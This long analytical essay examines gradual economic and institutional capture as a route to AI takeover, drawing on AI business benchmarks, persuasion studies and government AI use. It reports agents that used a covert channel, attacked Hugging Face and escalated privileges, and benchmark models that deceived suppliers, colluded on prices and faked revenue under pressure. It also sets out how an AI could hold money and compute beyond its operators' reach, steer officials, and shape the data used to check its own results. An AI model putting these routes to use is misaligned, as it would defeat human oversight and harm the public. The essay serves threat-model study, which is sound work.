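# Gradual Economic and Institutional Capture as a Route to AI Takeover

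## What gradual capture is and how it differs from a sudden takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold lasting control over the most important decisions and humans cannot regain it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the conventional picture of a takeover as a single decisive event. Gradual capture is a slower route to the same outcome, in which AI systems deliberately gather resources and institutional influence step by step until humans can no longer take back control.

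Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a company's most capable model copies itself to servers abroad. One night the copies disable power grids and military communications in several countries and demand that governments stand down. Within a week, either the model has taken control or it has failed and everyone knows it tried.

In the second case, a model does the work its customers pay for. Its instances trade, run warehouses and draft rules for short-staffed ministries, and companies with human directors hold the money the instances earn. A few of these companies go bankrupt, and a regulator closes another. Say, twelve years later, a government decides to withdraw the model, but payments, hospital supplies and even the drafting of the withdrawal order now depend on it. The minister is still in office and signs the order, but it has no effect.

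A sudden takeover is an attempt to seize control in one short, overt operation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares it to the coup of 11 September 1973 in Chile, when the military overthrew an elected government. "Sudden" describes only the open part, since plotters can prepare a coup in secret for a long time, and some plans would involve accumulating power before striking.

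### Basic terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment alone does not produce a takeover. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a misaligned system might stay under control if the safety measures around it are sufficient. To take over, the AI in both invented cases also has to seek power, most likely as a means to its other goals.

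There is limited evidence that real AI systems are misaligned and seek power. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, on models released up to mid-2025, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas. A misaligned AI that seeks power is therefore an assumption here, and the question is how far it could get through gradual capture.

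A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an actor, or a set of actors, would succeed in taking control if it tried. An AI could hold such a position and never use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, adds that the advantage is a matter of degree. Any attempt succeeds with some probability, and that probability may rise from one system to the next without any particular day on which a system acquires the advantage.

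A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that is visible enough to make people respond. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, also defined the term by an event's effect on a substantial fraction of the relevant people, including governments and AI researchers.

A possible example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, in an environment meant to have no connection to the outside world. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 of them used a covert message board and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get answers to their tests. In a separate incident, CBS News adds, OpenAI agents took over some of the company's infrastructure and raised their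 own privileges in software it hosted, and no outside group had publicly assessed how that happened. Seizing a company's computers falls far short of an AI takeover, but it gave the agents control that nobody had granted them. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*. Before the end of the month, politicians had introduced a bipartisan bill that would require AI companies to build in a single point of shutdown, according to the L.A. Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026).

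Some of the experts in WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) saw the incident as ordinary trial and error, and sceptics noted that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The incident meets the definition because people responded, whether or not they responded enough.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known statement of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, which works for AI systems too weak to do great harm. Above some level of capability, Yudkowsky argues, a misaligned system kills everyone, and nobody is left to correct the mistake. Developers must therefore get alignment right the first time they operate a system at that level, using lessons from weaker systems that may not carry over. He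 thinks people would eventually solve the problem if they had unlimited retries.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment an AI first holds a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on human safety depends on what the AI chooses to do and no longer on what it is able to do. People may not notice when that moment arrives, and getting through it safely does not guarantee safety later, since a stronger system may follow.

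He also narrows the argument by pointing out that humans can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, including a takeover attempt that they catch. They have sometimes got hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising where the stakes were lower. On his account, a core part of the worry is the further claim that no low-stakes setting resembles the dangerous one closely enough to learn from. Someone could reject that claim and accept the rest of Yudkowsky's argument.

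The AI faces a similar problem, because a failed strike would warn its developers, who would probably retrain the model or shut it down. Yudkowsky therefore expects a misaligned system to give no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain of victory.

A simple inequality shows what is at stake for the AI. Let *p* be the chance that an overt attempt succeeds now, and *w* the chance that the AI eventually gets control if it holds back. If a failed attempt ends its prospects, and control is worth the same whenever it comes, the attempt makes sense only when

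*p* > *w*.

An AI would not always need to be nearly certain of winning before it tried to take over. In a made-up example, an AI with a 20% chance of winning if it acted today and a 30% chance if it waited would wait. But if it expected its developers to replace it next month, its chance of winning by waiting might fall to 2%, and acting today would look attractive.

Gradual capture is one thing that could make *w* large. It also changes the first-try problem for both the AI and humans, because neither has to risk everything on a single step. The AI can lose a company and start another. Humans can discover a fraud, change a rule and see what happens next. Yudkowsky says a sudden strike would deny them this kind of learning. There is still a point after which humans cannot recover, but it may pass without any overt act.

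### Which kind of advantage gradual capture needs

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. The first two columns below follow his definitions, and the third applies them to gradual capture.

| Kind | Condition | Place in gradual capture |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent would succeed without the help of others | The end point if copies of a single model do the accumulating |
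| Coordination | A set of AI agents would succeed together, and is able to coordinate | The end point if different models pool what they hold |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating, and nearly all humans lose power | Not required, though it could bring a long accumulation to an abrupt end |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | The end point if separate agents each accumulate with no common plan |

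Carlsmith roughly treats AI instances as a single agent when they work towards the same outcomes in the world and share a causal history. By that standard, a thousand copies of one model running a thousand firms are one agent, as long as no copy cares mainly about itself. Two models from rival companies are two agents even if their goals happen to match.

In the simplest form of gradual capture, one AI system seeks a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith thinks this is the kind of advantage people can hope to prevent, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one system. But the rest of the world may come to rely on other AI agents for its strength. Defence against a superintelligent hacker might require superintelligent defenders, and the hacker and defenders together might then hold a coordination advantage.

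As Carlsmith says, this does not follow automatically, because the agents might have no unmonitored channel for making a plan. The July 2026 incident weakens that reassurance somewhat, because agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate when they were not supposed to. But they all worked inside one company, so the incident is weak evidence about collusion between competitors' models.

Long-term correlation is the kind closest in pace to gradual capture. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from a laboratory and spreads across server farms in one country, and later an unrelated agent does the same in another. The agents need not know about each other. Humans may have to deal with both at once if the escapes come days apart, but may have regained full control before the second begins if the gap is six months. Any slow route to control, planned or not, involves the same trade-off, because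 a longer window permits looser correlation but also gives people more time to notice and correct each case.

### Usefulness first

Part II of *What failure looks like*, written by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2019, gives a general account of how such a position could build up. Training searches through many possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own ends will also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to get influence. Developers therefore cannot use scores alone to distinguish it from a policy that simply does what they want.

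Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He is worried because a wide range of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies policies gradually, and a system might come to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Suppose some influence-seekers do get through. Early on, they gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They sell services that make money for their owners and themselves, and give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Now and then one misbehaves openly. For example, an automated company runs off with the money, or a law-enforcement system resists decommissioning. People understand the general danger but cannot measure it, and precautions are expensive, so a strong response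 may have to wait for a clear warning shot. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

In his main ending, a long accumulation of influence creates the conditions for a crash in which control is lost. At some point society could no longer recover from a simultaneous failure of its automated systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and the influence-seekers stop behaving as intended because they now gain more by competing for what is left. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a short-term correlation advantage.

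Gradual capture matches the alternative that Christiano describes more briefly. As bureaucracies, police and armies become automated, leaders may find that they hold office without controlling what their institutions do. For example, a commander might give an order that the automated systems do not carry out, and any emergency response might fail because it depends on the same systems. He writes that similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen through legal activity, manipulation or deception.

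A commenter under Christiano's post objected that this kind of language misleads readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. The commenter argued that by that stage every serious army would be robotic, and humans would give way because they could not win a fight. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A takeover can be bloodless because nobody resists when resistance would fail. Gradual capture therefore has to include gaining control over force, or over the people and systems that direct it, even if that force is never used.

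### Capture without a captor

Humans could also lose influence even if no AI seeks power. Part I of Christiano's post describes such a drift. Companies, governments and police forces use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and these measures diverge from what people care about. Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment describes a similar process. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

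Deliberate capture requires an AI system that tends to act in ways that increase its control. In practice, it differs from drift when people try to reverse it. Suppose a ministry decides that people should write its regulations again instead of AI. In a drift, the obstacles are cost, habit and a shortage of trained staff, which a determined government can in principle overcome. Under deliberate capture, the AI also works against the decision, and may slow the handover or help politicians who want to cancel it. If the government removes one dependence on the AI, the AI responds by building another.

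Christiano says there is no clear line between a system whose proxy goal has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy. He expects that large systems pursuing simple targets would eventually resist reform too. Investigators who saw only the outcome might be unable to tell which kind of system had produced it. Growing reliance on AI is therefore not, on its own, evidence of deliberate capture, although it would make deliberate capture easier.

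Social opposition matters both to unplanned drift and to deliberate power-gathering by an AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios based on drift for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", with feedback that only makes matters worse. An AI that was deliberately gathering power could adapt to opposition, which drift cannot do, but it would also have intentions to hide, and its opponents could discover them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists an autonomous AI "slowly accruing resources" among the events that might serve as a warning shot.

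The claim to test is that gradual capture can survive setbacks that would end a sudden strike, and that it would seldom cause alarm because most of its steps resemble ordinary business. But it is also slow, rivals contest it throughout, and it can be discovered at any point over several years. Whether a misaligned AI would be more likely to succeed this way than with a single strike depends on the size of each effect.

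## How an AI could acquire money and assets

An AI that wanted to capture power gradually would probably begin with money, because it could pay for computing power and for people to do what it cannot. It would have to earn an income and keep control of it, and could then spend the money or reinvest it.

In general, an AI system is not a legal person today, so it cannot own property, be a party to a contract or employ anyone. Whatever it earns belongs to someone else, usually the person or company operating it. But an AI would not need legal title to control money, as long as the owner kept following its suggestions. Similarly, a pension fund manager decides which investments to buy and sell for savers, who may never ask why.

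### Earning an income

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is one of the best-documented cases of an AI running a real business. For about a month in 2025, the AI company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the fridge for an hourly fee.

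The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

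The December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claude follow procedures, such as researching a price before quoting it. A second AI, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it granted customers special treatment about eight times as often as it refused. The AIs remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals.

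Simulations let researchers test newer models over longer periods. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in late September 2026 with an average balance of $15,515. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

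Newer models do not always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a score of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11,182 for the older Opus 5. Some models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after suspecting throughout the simulated year that it was being tested. It remembered details from the paper about the test and thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a real shop, unless it would be just as suspicious there.

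*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) simulates a harder restocking problem. One AI manages 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices for 180 simulated days. The machines share a warehouse, deliveries take days, and every visit to a machine costs money. Simulated demand is based on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. *AutoVend* compares five AI models with a rule-based program that uses standard inventory formulas. All 15 AI runs ended with more money than they started with, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. One of the weaker models, Kimi K3, reordered a product when it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse.

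*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days of trade among six AI-run firms that grow, roast and sell coffee. The model under test runs one of the two roasters. Three of the eight models tested earned less than a simple rule-based roaster. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, partly by negotiating lower prices from the farms, so much of its lead was money the farms would otherwise have received.

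*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run up to four online stores each. Around a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. The model that earned the most, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked only sixteenth at avoiding fraud, and four models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

| Simulation | Task and starting money | Best average result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine for a year, $500 | GPT-6 Astra: final balance of $15,515 | Strong human strategy: about $63,000 (estimate) |
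| AutoVend | 20 vending machines for 180 days, 40,000 yuan | GPT-6.1 Sol: net assets of about 309,000 yuan | Rule-based program: about 211,000 yuan |
| CoffeeBench | One coffee roaster for 90 days, $7,000 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: net income of $15,925 | Rule-based roaster: $3,163 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online stores for a year, 100,000 yuan | GPT-5.6 Sol: total assets of 1,431,425 yuan | Best model with downloadable weights: 416,252 yuan |

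The best models can run a profitable simulated business, though how well a model does seems to depend heavily on the business. Claude Sonnet 5.5 won the coffee simulation but came fourth of the five models in AutoVend, with less than half the assets of the rule-based program.

Results from the real economy are much weaker. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had made between zero and four sales each and had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so some of these may recover. But the vending simulations supply a stream of customers, so they don't test whether an AI can find its own, which is a large part of earning a living.

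### Deception and deals between rivals

An AI might earn more by cheating or making deals with its competitors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in Vending-Bench Arena, where several AIs run competing vending machines at one location and can email each other. Their instructions were to run a profitable business and did not mention deception or collusion.

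The researchers collected 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years involving 13 models. An AI judge sorted the emails, and software compared factual claims with the simulation's records. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. AI judges from two other developers gave lower figures, 11.5% and 10.4%. Every simulated year had at least one such email.

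The emails that Li and colleagues call "misaligned" did not necessarily come from agents with hidden goals. About 65% of the flagged emails made false factual claims, and some of those may have been mistakes. For example, the agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day.

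Summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 218 of the flagged emails and confirmed a dishonest intention in only 33. Summaries also showed that the models had knowingly misrepresented facts in 69 emails that had looked innocent. Both counts are probably too low because the summaries leave out part of the reasoning.

Agents were more likely to send a flagged email when they were short of stock or had recently received one from the same rival. These emails became less common over the year. The agents seem to have been reacting to their circumstances more than carrying out a long-term plan.

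These simulations also give some evidence on whether models from different developers would cooperate, which the July 2026 incident at OpenAI could not. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In September, Andon Labs found no collusion among three newer models, though all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in bargaining.

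To test the effect of pressure, Sugiura and colleagues told the AIs running both coffee roasters that they would lose their jobs unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other coffee at absurd prices so that both could record the revenue. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival firm, the trade went through in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro also made such trades in all three of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two of three, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

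So models from competing developers can strike dishonest bargains, at least when someone gives them a way to talk and a strong reason to cheat. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. An AI with a hidden goal of its own might be harder to deter, because a warning would not remove the goal.

### Holding the money

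In the simplest arrangement, any profit an agent makes sits in the account of the person or company that runs it. Claude's instructions in Project Vend included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine", but this had no legal force. In the project's second phase, Claude could create payment links to collect money from customers. Anthropic did not give it a way to make payments, so that it would always have to check with a human before buying anything.

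A company is a more durable arrangement because it continues to exist when its managers change. As a legal person, it can own accounts, land and other companies. An AI cannot legally own a company, and many countries require at least one human director. Banks also generally ask which people own or control a company before they open an account. An AI would therefore need people to sign documents on its behalf. They might do this because they believe in the business, or they might enjoy the income and stop reading what they sign.

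The human director of a company run by an AI could dismiss the AI, move the money or go to the police, and would be legally responsible for what the company did. The AI would therefore keep control only while the director cooperated. This is a serious weakness early on, when the business is small and a replacement manager is easy to find. It would matter less if nobody else could run the business any more.

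A cryptocurrency wallet separates control from ownership more sharply. Anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend its contents, and software can create a wallet and store the key without an identity check. A court might decide that the coins belong to the agent's operator, but the operator could not move them without the key.

Cryptocurrency can be hard for an AI agent to spend or keep. Exchanges that convert it into ordinary money usually check who their customers are, and the issuers of some dollar-linked coins can freeze them. An operator who controls the agent's server may be able to copy the key. If a thief took the coins, the agent could not sue, because it has no legal standing.

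### Reinvesting the profit

An owner who sees good returns has good reason to reinvest in the business. This gives the AI more money to manage, even if the owner does not share its goals or know about them. The owner can instead withdraw the profit and spend it, and the business will owe tax either way.

Models in the simulations could reinvest as they liked, but most did not get better at it. Shi and colleagues compared an early month of each AutoVend run with a late one and found that daily growth in assets had slowed in 13 of the 15 runs. Some models had improved their pricing or wasted less stock, but storage and restocking visits cancelled out the gains. Growth may have slowed partly because there were only 20 vending machines, which limited sales.

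Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down over the year. A human buyer who dealt with the same suppliers for a year would be expected to learn at least how to get lower prices from them.

An AI pursuing gradual capture could build a fortune from reinvested profits only if its returns held up as the business grew. A model that manages one shop well might fail to learn a second trade, or its first market might have no room left for growth. GPT-5.6 Sol made a fourteenfold gain in a year, but it started with a small sum in a simulated market, and there is no reason to expect a large company to grow at anything like that rate.

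### Hiring people

Software cannot carry boxes or attend a meeting in person, so an AI with physical assets needs people. It cannot employ them itself, but a company can let it choose applicants, set shifts and give instructions. The company remains the employer and has to obey employment law.

Claude ran into this limit in the second phase of Project Vend. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claude said the decision would need approval from the chief executive, which was another AI.

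Andon Labs has since put an AI called Luna in charge of a physical shop with a three-year lease and human employees, and has opened a café in Sweden. An AI cannot legally be a tenant or employer, so a person or company must be responsible for the lease and wages, but the employees may still spend their working day carrying out an AI's decisions.

Having employees could be useful to an AI seeking power, because staff get used to following its instructions and can do things in the physical world. But employees can also refuse an odd request, talk about it or resign. Each new hire increases both what the AI can do and the number of people who might notice something wrong.

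### Buying computing power

Computing power would probably be an AI's most important purchase, because it would let the AI run more copies of itself. Cloud providers rent servers to customers with an account and a means of payment, and the legal customer is a person or a company. An AI with access to a company's account could rent more servers, but the company would get the bill.

Some agents might try to do without a human customer. A self-sovereign agent controls its own money, pays for its own computing and does not depend on a human operator. It would sell some service for cryptocurrency, keep the key to its wallet, and use the income to rent servers. If one provider cut it off, it could start a copy with another. Its makers might be unable to stop it, although the companies that own the servers still could.

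Developers of the strongest models usually keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on their own servers. An agent that relied on one of these models would have to buy access from the developer, who could close its account. It could avoid this by using a model whose weights anyone can download, but those models tend to earn less. In E-Commerce Bench, the best of them finished with less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's assets, and in CoffeeBench the best made less than a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5.5's profit.

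The agent would also have to cover its costs, which can be modest. Sugiura and colleagues paid an average of $116 to have GPT-6 Astra run its coffee firm for 90 simulated days, and about $2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But an agent that keeps losing money will eventually run out. A hypothetical agent with $600 that loses $5 a day would last 120 days.

This makes it risky for an AI with a weak business to have no owner. An owner can put in more money after a bad month, as the operators of AI-run shops can today, while a self-sovereign agent has only its savings. An AI trying to gather power might well prefer a wealthy, inattentive human owner, at least until its income was secure.

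### From a shop to economic power

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that more capable AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight." Anthropic's own AI-run shop was very far from doing this, and today's AI-run businesses still are.

GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 profit in Vending-Bench was simulated, so it measures skill and left the model with no money. Real businesses such as those in Project Vend handle actual money, but it belongs to people who can close the account, replace the model or take the profit. Gradual capture would require an AI to keep assets even after their owner tried to take them back, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI could do that.

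The sums are also tiny. An AI that matched GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit of about $15,000 a year per machine would need nearly 67,000 machines to make $1 billion a year. It would actually need more, because the best locations would soon be taken and competitors would respond. An AI would more likely become rich in a business that software can expand cheaply, such as trading or selling its own services, and none of these tests directly covers such businesses.

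The present gap may not last. Project Vend went from losing money to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and companies have a commercial reason to remove the human approvals that slow their agents down. If they do, AI systems could manage large sums before anyone has worked out how an owner would get the money back from an uncooperative system.

Even a wealthy AI would gain control over people only once they could no longer easily replace what it sold, or once the officials who could restrain it relied on its money or work. An AI-run vending business would not have this control over its customers, because they could buy their snacks somewhere else if it closed.

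## How economic weight becomes influence over institutions

Institutional capture occurs when an outside party steers a public or private body towards that party's interests while the body keeps its formal authority. A captured regulator still issues licences, but its decisions favour the outside party over the public. Social scientists developed the idea to explain how businesses influence governments. An AI that controlled money through companies could use many of the same methods. If it also worked for the institution, it would have methods that ordinary lobbyists lack.

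### Capture in the social sciences

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. This contrasts with the common view that governments introduce regulation to protect the public. A government can compel people to do things, which even the largest company cannot. Stigler thought an industry would seek to use this power to get money, limits on new competitors, rules that hurt substitutes for its products, and fixed prices.

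Cash is often the least attractive favour an industry can seek from government, because new firms enter the industry to share it. US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler estimated that a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters would probably have rejected the limits in a direct vote, but they cannot vote on every issue, so they leave most decisions to representatives. A compact group of producers also organises more easily than a mass of consumers, as the economics publication ProMarket (2021) explains. The producers can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office.

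Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States with many farm trucks allowed heavier vehicles, as did states where rail journeys were long and trucks competed poorly with trains. States with better roads also set looser limits, which is equally consistent with concern for the public. Together the three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These results are respectable evidence that interest groups matter, but they hardly show that industries get their way "as a rule", a phrase that a critic in ProMarket calls an overclaim.

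In *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used a 1999 survey of firms in countries moving from communism to a market economy, and distinguished three practices often lumped together as corruption. State capture means paying officials privately to shape the rules. Influence means shaping the rules without such payments, and administrative corruption means bribing officials over how they apply the rules. Large, established firms with formal ties to the state tended to have influence already. New firms were more likely to turn to state capture, partly to make up for weak legal protection of their property.

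An AI could be in either position. A model that half of a country's ministries already use would resemble an established firm, and could have influence without bribing anyone. A newly founded company run by an AI would resemble the newcomers. Because the AI would have no legal right to the company's property, it might have an unusually strong reason to pay for protection, although each person it bribed would become a witness.

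The political scientist Elizabeth Dávid-Barrett defines state capture more broadly, as narrow groups taking control of the institutions and processes that produce public policy. This definition suits AI better, because an AI could take part in those processes as a tool. It might use its position to win government contracts or favour licensing rules that rival models could not meet. It might also favour laws that let software own property or that make shutdown orders slower to obtain.

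An AI could gain such a hold through four main channels: lobbying and funding, advice that officials come to rely on, decisions they delegate to it, and control of the information an institution uses to judge its own results.

### Lobbying and funding

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Deception* that wealthy people and companies have long used deception to keep their power, by giving politicians selective information, funding misleading research and manipulating the legal system. Park and colleagues argue that if AI systems came to decide how most resources are used, they could pay for the same methods, and the humans nominally in charge might become "mere figureheads".

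An AI could start to influence institutions without controlling most of the world's resources, since industries have won favourable rules with far less. But the AI would need people to sign off on its donations and lobbying contracts. For example, an AI managing a profitable logistics company could recommend that the directors fund a research institute whose work favours automated licensing. The directors might agree because the company would benefit too. In a public register of lobbyists, this would look like a company pursuing its ordinary interests.

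Stigler also described limits on what political influence can achieve: official procedures are slow and expensive, small firms get more say than their market share would give them, and powerful outsiders can force their way into the discussion. Money would therefore let an AI compete with other interests for political influence, but would not guarantee that it won. A new government could also reverse any gains. The AI's influence might be harder to remove if it became part of an institution's daily work.

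### Advice that officials rely on

Reliance on AI advice can grow without anyone deciding that it should. An official might first ask an AI to summarise the replies to a public consultation, and check the summary against the originals. After a year without a serious mistake, she stops checking. She then asks the AI which options to put to the minister, and though she still chooses, she chooses only from the ones it suggests. The junior analysts who used to prepare the options move to other jobs.

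*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that politicians, too, may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Park and colleagues worry that people will defer to systems that flatter them. They cite an experiment in which people followed a confident but untrustworthy AI chess adviser even though they also had advice from a trustworthy one.

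The best evidence on how well an AI can change someone's mind comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical discussion lasted 14 minutes.

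Members of the public could win only a £10 bonus, but the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and some prepared at length. The AI models still outperformed every group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | None | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 5.6 points |
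| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 3 weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 5.9 points |

Most of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its factual claims then fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

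The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from the amount of information it can supply. The information did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could also hardly tell when their partner was giving false information. This is worrying for an official who receives long, confident briefings and has no time to check them.

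In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it is the best evidence of how long the effects of a single conversation last.

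An AI could not capture an institution with an effect that shrinks so much in a year unless it could keep renewing that effect. Officials who use an AI every day would give it that opportunity, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, and they call for research on them. Their participants were also survey volunteers talking to strangers, whereas an official would have colleagues to consult and opponents to answer, and might lose her job over a bad decision.

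### Delegated decisions

Advice becomes delegation when officials approve recommendations without really considering them. Governments already use AI in work that could develop this way. According to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, the US Department of Homeland Security planned to use AI on documents for more than 10% of its freedom-of-information requests, or around 100,000 to 140,000 requests, by the end of September 2026. At its border agency, Google's tools recommend which passages to black out, and employees review the cases afterwards.

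*ICE wants AI to take on more of its legal workload* (Wilkers, 2026) reported in October that the US immigration enforcement agency was looking for software to help its lawyers manage litigation and investigations. US agencies are also experimenting with AI in writing regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described increasing concern that this would make their decisions harder to explain and defend.

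These cases show agencies giving AI systems more work, but not a system pushing decisions towards its own goals or an agency trying and failing to take the work back. The employees who review the systems' recommendations are an important safeguard, but they offer less protection if they rarely disagree, as may happen when a reviewer has only two minutes per document.

### Information about results

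An institution needs a way to tell whether it is doing its job. A hospital regulator might count complaints, reinspect a sample of hospitals and compare its ratings with death rates. An AI that ran these checks could protect its position without inventing any figures. It could choose a sample that contained few of its own mistakes, or class a harmful decision as a matter of judgement instead of an error.

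This channel is especially useful to an AI seeking power because it can hide what happens in the others. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without AI help. A second system from another developer could check the first, but two copies of one model might miss the same problems.

The redaction tools also affect oversight by journalists and citizens, who can use freedom-of-information requests to see what an agency has done. An expert quoted by Engadget warned that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy", meaning secrecy that serves the government. A misaligned AI that recommended redactions could also hide evidence about itself if the reviewing staff did not notice.

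### A regulator in three steps

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how the channels could combine. A regulator receives 60,000 licence applications a year and has 300 caseworkers, who each decide 200 of them.

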